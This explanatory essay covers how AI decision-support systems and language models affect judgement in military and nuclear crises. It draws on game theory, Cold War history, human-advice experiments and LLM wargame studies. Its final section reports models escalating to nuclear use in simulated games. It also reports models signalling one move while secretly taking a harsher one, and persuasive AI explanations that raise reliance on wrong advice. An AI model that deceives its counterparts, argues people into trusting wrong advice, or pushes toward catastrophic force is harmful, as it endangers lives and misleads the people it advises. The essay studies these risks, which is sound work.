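A warning changes Blue's decision only if it moves the estimate across the 57% threshold. If Blue would have waited without the warning, better information can only add strikes, and if Blue would have struck, it can only prevent them. Setting the alarm differently doesn't remove the problem because, as Schelling pointed out, a system may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error usually increases the other.

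### When both sides rely on machines

So far, Red has ignored Blue's machine. Now suppose that Red has an identical machine and strikes whenever its alarm sounds, and that Blue knows this. Even if Red has no plan to attack, there is a 10% chance that its machine will give a false alarm and Red will strike. Blue's machine can look for Red's preparations, but it can't detect a false alarm that hasn't happened yet. In the milder crisis, if Blue's machine stays silent, the chance of attack now falls only to about 12%, instead of about 3%.

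That is still far below the threshold, but the risk grows with each day of the crisis. If Red's machine had a 2% chance each day of setting off a mistaken attack, the chance over two months would be about 70%. Schelling's analysis of a game with many turns implies that, if both sides expect the crisis to last that long, whoever can move first should strike at once, even though neither machine has raised an alarm.

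Machines that monitor each other can also reproduce the nervousness model. If Blue's program raises its threat score when Red's forces go on alert, and Red's program does the same, each side's precautions become evidence of a threat to the other, even if the officers on both sides are calm.

But a machine can also change the losses in the game. The table shows how Blue's threshold moves when one loss changes and the others stay the same.

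| What changes | Blue's loss | Blue's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As before | 57% |
| Blue gets enough warning to protect its forces | Waiting when Red strikes: 75 instead of 100 | 89% |
| Red gets enough warning to protect its forces | Striking when Red waits: 60 instead of 40 | 67% |
| Blue can find Red's hidden missiles | Striking when Red waits: 10 instead of 40 | 25% |

Blue may therefore benefit from Red having a good warning system. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. Software that finds hidden missiles has the opposite effect, because it makes an attack more attractive to Blue and gives Red a reason to fire the missiles before losing them.

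### RYAN and the autumn of 1983

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was already using a computer to assess the danger of an American attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered a worldwide search for signs of it. The operation became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

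The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the Soviet computer model in a 1990 report, declassified in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data into a score for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. Soviet analysts regarded 60 as safe and 40 as dangerously low. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. But Soviet weakness would predict an attack only if the United States would strike once it was strong enough, and Soviet leaders still needed to find out whether it would.

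KGB officers abroad looked for more direct signs. Moscow told the London station to watch for lights on late at the Ministry of Defence and for unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later described a vicious circle in which he and his colleagues, who did not believe an attack was coming, reported the signs Moscow had asked for, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation. Like the five launches on Petrov's screen, these reports had a common cause, so they added much less evidence than their number suggested.

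Historians disagree about how close this came to causing a war in November 1983, during NATO's Able Archer exercise. The advisory board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and American documents released in 2021 describe Soviet air force units preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. But the historian Simon Miles argued in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack and that RYAN was still far from fully working. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported at the time that NATO was not preparing for war. The evidence that the Soviet air force went on alert is stronger than the evidence that RYAN's figures contributed to the alert.

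Leonard Perroots, who was in charge of intelligence for the US air force in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level. The advisory board thought his advice was right but lucky, because he did not know how alarmed the Soviet forces were. In the nervousness example, both sides reach 25% if each reacts to the other, but if one side refuses to react, it stays at 5% and the other reaches only 9%.

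### Would AI forecasts calm a crisis?

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, gives the main arguments that AI will make crises more dangerous. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) applies the *security dilemma*, in which measures that one state takes for its own defence make another feel less safe. A state may improve its surveillance and conventional weapons without intending a nuclear attack, but its rival may see these improvements as a threat to its own nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), Johnson accepts that AI could improve commanders' awareness and seem to give them more time. But he also expects it to speed up warfare, leaving less time to notice a rival's attempt to signal restraint. He acknowledges that these arguments are mostly deductive, since there is little evidence about nuclear escalation to test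 them against.

The case for optimism about AI forecasts starts from James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they fail to reach it is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to exaggerate both. Forecasts that both sides trusted would make bluffing harder. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum post, cites evidence that states with reconnaissance satellites are less likely to be involved in disputes with many casualties. This is weak support for the idea that better information could prevent wars, because states that can afford satellites also differ from other states in many other ways.

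Better information also does not always reduce the risk of war. In a chapter by Balsgaard and Thomas Jensen, one state makes a demand after receiving an imperfect signal of how willing the other is to fight. Perfect information would prevent war, since the first state would never demand too much. But improving an imperfect signal sometimes makes war more likely, because a state with good but fallible evidence that its rival will back down may make a demand it would not otherwise have risked.

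Researchers have done little direct testing with experienced officials. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games in 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and the other did not. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no statistically significant difference in how the two groups responded to the opening crisis. CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory, and argues that a system trained on historical data would treat war as the rare event it is.

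With 29 players, though, a fairly large effect could have gone unnoticed. The organisers had also scripted the rival's moves, so the players' precautions could not change its behaviour or start a spiral of mutual fear. In the discussions, players worried that the rival's software might mistake extra surveillance for preparations to attack, but they recommended the surveillance anyway. They hoped that direct communication would clear up any misunderstanding. By Baliga and Sjöström's reasoning, communication would do more to resolve doubts about the rival's intentions than to correct errors in its warning system.

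## How a machine's assessment enters a person's judgement

A *decision-support system* is software that gives a person an assessment or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Its output can affect the decision by changing how likely the person thinks the threat is, how likely a threat has to be before they will act (the action threshold), or how ambiguous the situation feels. More than one of these can change at once, and an observer who sees only the final choice can't tell which did.

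In the vehicle example, the commander who has heard one alarm puts the chance of a real threat at 15%. This is below the 58% threshold, so the commander should wait. Now suppose a decision-support system gives a figure of 67%.

### Three channels

The most obvious channel is the probability. A commander who simply adopts the machine's figure will fire, because 67% is above the threshold.

The machine's output can also lower the threshold. A commander who waits and is then attacked will have to explain why they ignored a recorded warning. If that prospect makes missing an attack count twice as much, the threshold falls from 58% to 41%. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence of a similar effect. Participants answered questions, read an analysis by a large language model (an AI system trained on text that responds in text,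 such as a chatbot), and could then revise their answers. Their average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Their written reasons suggest that some changed their minds because the analysis had made a bad outcome vivid, so overlooking it seemed worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because a vivid account of an attack may also make the attack seem more likely.

The machine's assessment could reduce or increase ambiguity. A precise figure may make the odds feel known. But a machine's estimate of 67% also conflicts with the commander's own estimate of 15%. People tend to dislike disagreement between sources, and in earlier experiments it made officials more willing to delay.

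Under maxmin, the new figure's effect depends on how the commander treats it. After one alarm, the commander's range was 3.5% to 27%. Suppose the commander doubts the machine's 67% but can't rule it out, and so makes it the new top of the range. The worst expected loss from waiting rises from 27 to 67, but the worst expected loss from firing stays at 69, so the commander still waits. If the machine's figure were 70%, the worst expected loss from waiting would be 70, and the commander would fire despite doubting the figure.

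### How far people move toward advice

Researchers measure the first channel with the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the adviser's, as a fraction of the distance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The commander has to move about 43 of the 52 percentage points between 15% and 67% to reach the threshold, so the advice changes the decision only if its weight is above about 0.83.

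People rarely give advice that much weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that the average weight depended on how good the adviser seemed to be. The last column applies this to the commander.

| Description of the adviser | Average weight | Commander's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
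| Suggests low quality | 0.32 | 32% |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 34% |
| Suggests high quality | 0.48 | 40% |

None of these estimates comes near the 58% threshold for shooting. But if the warning also lowers that threshold to 41%, giving the warning a weight of about 0.5 is enough to reach it, and people give a well-regarded adviser almost that much weight. Together, the higher estimate and the lower threshold can nearly lead to a shot, though neither would alone.

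In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar figure for advice from AI. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each of them one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final choices. Within that average, 19% of participants changed nothing, while those who revised generally made about half the suggested adjustment. Averages can mislead more seriously when the choice is between firing and waiting. If a third of commanders adopted a machine's estimate that was high enough to justify firing, and the rest ignored it, the average weight given to the estimate would be only 0.33, but that third would fire.

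It is harder to say how much weight a person should give the advice. When two people independently guess a distance, the average of their guesses is usually more accurate than one guess, so Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 0.5 as rational. With the probability of a threat, the right answer depends on what evidence each estimate uses. If the machine used only the same sensor alarm, and its 67% depends on an assumption that the sensor hardly ever sounds for harmless vehicles, a commander who knows the true error rate should give that figure no weight. If the machine started from the same 1% base rate but used entirely separate evidence, such as camera footage, the alarm and the footage support each other, and Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 97%, which is higher than either estimate. A commander who doesn't know how the machine's figure was produced can't tell which of these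 answers is right, however accurate the machine has been in the past.

### Better discrimination or a lower bar

Suppose officers stop more attackers once they have a machine's advice. They may have become better at telling attackers from harmless vehicles, or they may simply be firing more readily at everything. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of real threats that a person acts on, and the false alarm rate F, the share of harmless cases they act on:

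sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the person distinguishes threats from harmless cases. The criterion measures how much evidence they demand before acting, and a lower value means that they demand less. Here are three hypothetical officers:

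| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Machine improves discrimination | 80% | 12% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Machine lowers the criterion | 82% | 33% | 1.4 | −0.2 |

Among the 9,900 harmless vehicles in the earlier example, the officer with no machine fires on 1,980, the second officer on 1,188 and the third on 3,267. A count of attackers stopped leaves out this difference, and by that count alone both machines seem to help.

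A lower criterion is not always a mistake. To minimise expected losses, the commander should fire when

P(evidence given threat) / P(evidence given no threat) > (1 − p)/p × 70/50

where p is the probability of a threat before the evidence arrives. With a base rate of 1%, the right-hand side is about 139. One sensor alarm has a ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, which is too low. Two independent alarms have a ratio of 324, which is high enough. The right-hand side falls if threats become more common or if a miss becomes more harmful, and either would justify demanding less evidence. A lower criterion therefore doesn't reveal whether the machine's advice changed a person's view of the probability or their action threshold.

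Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures in an experiment where 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But compared with people who worked alone, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people who received a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also received an explanation. The exploration tools made no significant difference to the criterion.

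Benk and Miller also report that people who knew more about the task were better at it but no less susceptible to this shift. These "experts" were members of the public who were good at word puzzles, so the finding may not apply to trained officers. Participants were also strongly reluctant at first to say that a theme was present, so a lower criterion could have corrected a bias that a commander who already fires too readily would not have.

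### Following alarms and trusting silence

An alarm system gives information when it is silent as well as when it sounds. Researchers use *compliance* to mean acting on an alarm and *reliance* to mean holding back because there is no alarm. A person may have good reason to do one and not the other. In the vehicle example, the commander should trust the silence far more than the alarm, because only 15% of alarms indicate a real threat, while the chance of a threat when the sensor is silent is about 0.1%.

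Frequent false alarms damage people's trust in an alarm both when it sounds and when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a gauge for failures. Of the four groups, one had a perfect alarm and another had an alarm that gave many false alarms. Students with the false alarms followed only 35% of them, so they were checking the gauge for themselves. They also steered worse than the perfect-alarm group when no alarm was sounding. Although their alarm never missed a failure, they had apparently stopped trusting its silence and were watching the gauge when they could have been steering.

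An alarm that missed failures reduced students' trust in its silence but not in its alerts. Students whose alarm gave false alarms were also worse at detecting failures than students whose alarm missed them (d′ of 2.04 against 2.61). The size of these effects may not carry over to real systems, because each group had about eight students and the alarm was unusually bad.

Designers often accept false alarms to avoid misses, as Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) note of automated target recognition in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. The smoke-detector principle supports this choice if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but only as long as people still respond to the alarms. If a sensor detects 90% of attackers but operators come to act on only half of its alarms, they will stop only 45% of attackers unless they can tell real alarms from false ones.

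This loss of response, known as the *cry-wolf effect*, does not always grow steadily with the error rate. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored warnings in both the more and the less reliable condition, and some earlier driving studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. Wording may also matter. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, the public's response to volcano warnings weakens most when people take each alert as a yes-or-no prediction that turns out to be wrong.

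### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine, which American officers showed in June 1980. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its two usual forms. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as the commander would by firing on a harmless vehicle because the machine flagged it. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine didn't alert them, as the commander would by ignoring men with rifles because the sensor gave no alert. Automation bias can therefore lead a person to use force or to hold back, depending on the machine's mistake.

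The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performed better than a person.

Whether a person is making either error depends on how accurate the machine is, so deferring to it is not a bias in itself. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who are told to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely.

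People are more likely to trust a machine too much when it is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research in which both experts and novices monitored highly reliable systems too little. People are more likely to be averse to using a machine when they can see its errors or are confident in their own ability. Both problems can occur in the same task. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave 80 students an aid that was either better or worse than they were at spotting faulty products. The students relied too little on the better aid, but also used the worse one when they should have ignored it. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people may treat the aid as a teammate who should have some say, instead of asking whether it is better than they are.

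*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) found that people can also rely on a machine while underusing it. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements were true, with money at stake. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and knew that the estimates were *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. They could also search the internet.

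When the AI was certain that a statement was true, people spent about 40% less time on it than when the AI put the probability at 50%. But they still followed the AI too little, and would have been right more often by copying it whenever it put the probability below 33% or above 69%. When it gave 50%, and so was no help, they were right 62% of the time. Overall they were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI alone (73.3%).

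Agarwal and colleagues attribute the underuse of AI assessments mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. When participants were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. They gave the AI's figure about the right weight for its accuracy, but gave their own impressions too much. Participants' reduced effort had only a modest effect on accuracy. Overconfidence may not be the only reason people underuse advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants favoured their own judgement even when researchers had told them how accurate they and their adviser were, so a mistaken belief about who was more accurate was not the cause.

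In a second stage, people were right 68.9% of the time without the AI and 72.3% with it. Accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, involving people at all would add almost nothing to accuracy on this task.

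These results give little support for letting a machine decide when to fire. The researchers had tens of thousands of labelled statements to calibrate the AI with, but nobody has a comparable record of attacks. The AI also faced no enemy trying to deceive it. The drop in effort is more worrying for a commander, who might use an extra minute to call a second sensor crew.

### Scores and arguments

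A language model can argue for its assessment, whereas a score of 67% comes with no reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such arguments are powerful. In its experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a control conversation, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

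The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People were also very bad at noticing inaccuracies. A commander might therefore give a long assessment more weight than a short one even if the additional claims are wrong.

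Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, but that matters little when the decision takes minutes. However, their AI had instructions to persuade, and they compared it with human persuaders, not with a bare score. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied AI advice on a donation. People found the AI more convincing than a human adviser, but they donated no differently from people who had received no advice.

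Studies that directly compare AI predictions with and without reasons have mixed results. Choi and colleagues added a short rationale to half of their pension recommendations and found no detectable effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict strangers' incomes or whether students would pass a course. People followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation, but they did so whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy didn't improve. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without increasing reliance any further.

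In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, explanations raised people's accuracy on logic questions from a law school admission test to 72.5%, from 48.5% with predictions alone. The AI by itself scored 60%. The results probably differ because readers can check a logical argument step by step, but can't check a plausible story about why a stranger earns a high salary. Readers can also check an argument that two sensors share a power supply, but an argument about what an enemy intends is closer to the salary story.

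Citations, like explanations, can make people more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that doctors whose own answer was wrong adopted correct AI advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. Doctors whose own answer was right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time with one. The doctors judged whether a citation supported the advice, so those who already found the advice convincing may have been more likely to say that it did.

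Whether such openness helps depends on the machine's accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for how often an advised person is right, assuming that the person and the machine make their mistakes independently:

accuracy = h × m + h × (1 − m) × (1 − w) + (1 − h) × m × r

Here h and m are how often the person and the machine are right on their own. When the two disagree, r is how often the person takes right advice and w is how often they take wrong advice. For a person who is right 70% of the time alone, the doctors' figures give:

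| Machine's accuracy | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 79% |
| 60% | 74% | 66% |

The more convincing advice helps slightly when it comes from the better machine, but when it comes from the worse one, it leaves the person less accurate than if they had received no advice.

### Patriot and the Vincennes

Two American military accidents show that people can kill by trusting a machine or by failing to take in what it shows them. Both involved air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles and can either fire by themselves or leave the decision to a person.

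During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system twice misclassified allied aircraft as threats, and the resulting shootdowns killed three people. Kahn and colleagues describe how the Army had taught operators to trust the system. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training consisted largely of drills, and the system had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. But in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and an operator made an error of commission by confirming the attack on the misidentified target. A Defense Science Board review in 2005 also blamed the displays, software and operating procedures, so the operators' trust was only one of several causes.

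The Navy trained crews of its Aegis system to rely more on their own judgement. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. The warning gave the crew reason to think an attack was more likely, and the memory of the Stark may have lowered their action threshold by making them more afraid of missing a real attack.

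The Vincennes incident, which Kahn and colleagues present as a case of bias against automation, is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than they suggest. The crew seem to have misread or overlooked the data under stress, and Kahn and colleagues' account does not show that anyone considered the correct reading and rejected it.

Whether distrust of machines makes people more restrained depends on what the machines tend to show. Petrov's distrust led him to hold back because his computer showed an attack. On the Vincennes, the computer showed a harmless aircraft, but the crew disregarded it and fired on an airliner that more trust in the machine would probably have saved. In the 2003 case, less trust might have saved the allied aircraft.

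## What language models advise in simulated crises

Researchers have tested whether large language models lean toward force or restraint by putting them into invented crises with no human making the decisions. Models have often escalated in long games that they were trying to win. When researchers instead asked eight models for single recommendations in a wide range of crises, the models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons, although some were fairly quick to threaten their use.

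### The first simulations

In each wargame in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a single language model played all eight nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear strike (rules as described by Elbaum and Panter, 2025, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of their written reasons appealed to deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

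On this scale, one nuclear strike outweighs 29 peaceful actions, so a nation can have a high score even if it is peaceful on most days. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, with rare violent outliers. GPT-4-Base, the model that escalated most, was the only one trained without *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Commercial chatbots normally go through this training, so GPT-4-Base is a poor guide to how they behave.

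Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The game occasionally replaced a model's action with a more forceful one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

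The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but did not show the models the scores. The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached each of four levels. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland.

| | Nuclear signalling (125) | Tactical nuclear use (450) | Threat of strategic strikes (850) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
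|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. On average, individual players used them in 76% of their games. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser nuclear action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

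The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which made up 7% of all actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

The models' private notes contained a lot of reasoning about deception and resolve. Claude kept to its public signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. In one game, it wrote that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway, writing that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Gemini described its own unpredictability as useful. GPT-5.2 wrote about avoiding a spiral and, when it did use nuclear weapons, about hitting only military targets. These notes do not prove why a model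 made a choice, because the reasons it gives may not have influenced that choice.

GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in games without a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games, but in all of its appearances in games with a fixed deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. If it is, the model may also be less restrained when advising on threat warnings, which people usually have to act on or dismiss quickly.

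*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, also reports that models usually keep nuclear use limited. It describes stalemates, pauses and bargaining as the most common outcomes, with few decisive victories.

### The same models in other tests

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked which of five actions a particular state should take. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9%).

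Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found the opposite with a different kind of question. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed side in a contest over a resource. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win, a nuclear strike would win immediately, and the other side could not retaliate. It did not mention civilians. Five models recommended launching in most runs, even when their side was already sure to win.

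GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results:

| Task for GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Recommend one of five actions in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Lead a state in a game with no deadline | 17% of appearances |
| Lead a state in a game with a deadline | 100% of appearances |
| Advise, in English, a side that wins at once by launching | 100% of answers |

Nuclear use was more common in Payne's games than in single recommendations partly because the games gave the players more chances to choose it. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two players about 32 chances in total. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, it would happen in about 48% of games. Payne found it in 95%, roughly twice that rate, so the length of the games cannot be the only reason for the gap.

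Claude Sonnet 4, one of Payne's three models, rarely escalated in an earlier experiment. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked models to make a single choice between negotiating, matching a rival's move and escalating, with the same expected value for each option. The models escalated once in 720 decisions on English-language crises. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore escalated at most once in those crises, yet it used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its appearances in the later games. The models in the earlier experiment were less passive than their single escalation suggests, because they often matched the rival's move. In a border dispute, they did so 75% of the time when the text described a loss to prevent and 32% of the time when it described a gain to be made.

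### Does the game invite escalation?

Dustin League and William Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect models escalate because the game gives them something to win. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the model players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. These results are suggestive, but each version was run only a few times. The games also differed from Payne's in letting players make any move instead of choosing from a menu, and League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference mattered.

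Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, look for the cause in the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and very little is available on how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly overstate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. This would help explain why Payne's models never made a concession. But GPT-5.2's training texts were the same in every test, so they cannot explain why its answers varied so much between tests.

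Panda and Reddie also object, correctly, that games between models reveal nothing about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. The games are still relevant to someone deciding whether to take a model's advice, who needs to know how the model behaves.

Real users may push models toward force in the same way that critics say these games do. A commander who asks for advice will probably state a goal and a deadline. Jensen and colleagues point out that staff officers also commonly prepare a short list of options for a leader to compare. To check whether their own list had distorted the results, the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the topics, the alternatives they gave mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

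### How easily the advice changes

Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera and colleagues' game to see whether users without technical skill could make a model less forceful. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Asking the model to balance its objectives against the risks | 28% |
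| Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero | 48% |
| Asking the model to think about de-escalation first | 57% |

Asking about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, and escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A model that never recommends force would score well on escalation but would also fail to recommend force in response to a real attack. If a single sentence can make a model more restrained, the wording can also be changed to make it more forceful.

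Changing the language of a simulation or the country being advised can affect a model's advice in ways a user might not expect. In Touchent's test, when Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, it recommended launching in 40% of runs in English but never in Japanese. Telling it to write out all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. That difference is not necessarily a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

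Repeating a question can change the answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing that advice at least once. The officer could then pass on only the answer they wanted.

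### Comparison with human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of graduate students who had already played four simulations, three of them about international tensions. Given the same briefings and options, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, which is about what random choice would produce, since each decision had three to six options.

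Students and models both chose harsher actions in the second round, and the increase was largest for Gemini and Claude. Yet the models' explanations focused mainly on stability, cooperation and reducing risk, so an official who judged the advice by its tone could overlook how harsh the recommended actions were. The students were not experienced officials, however, and their choices were not necessarily right.

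### Leading a state and advising one

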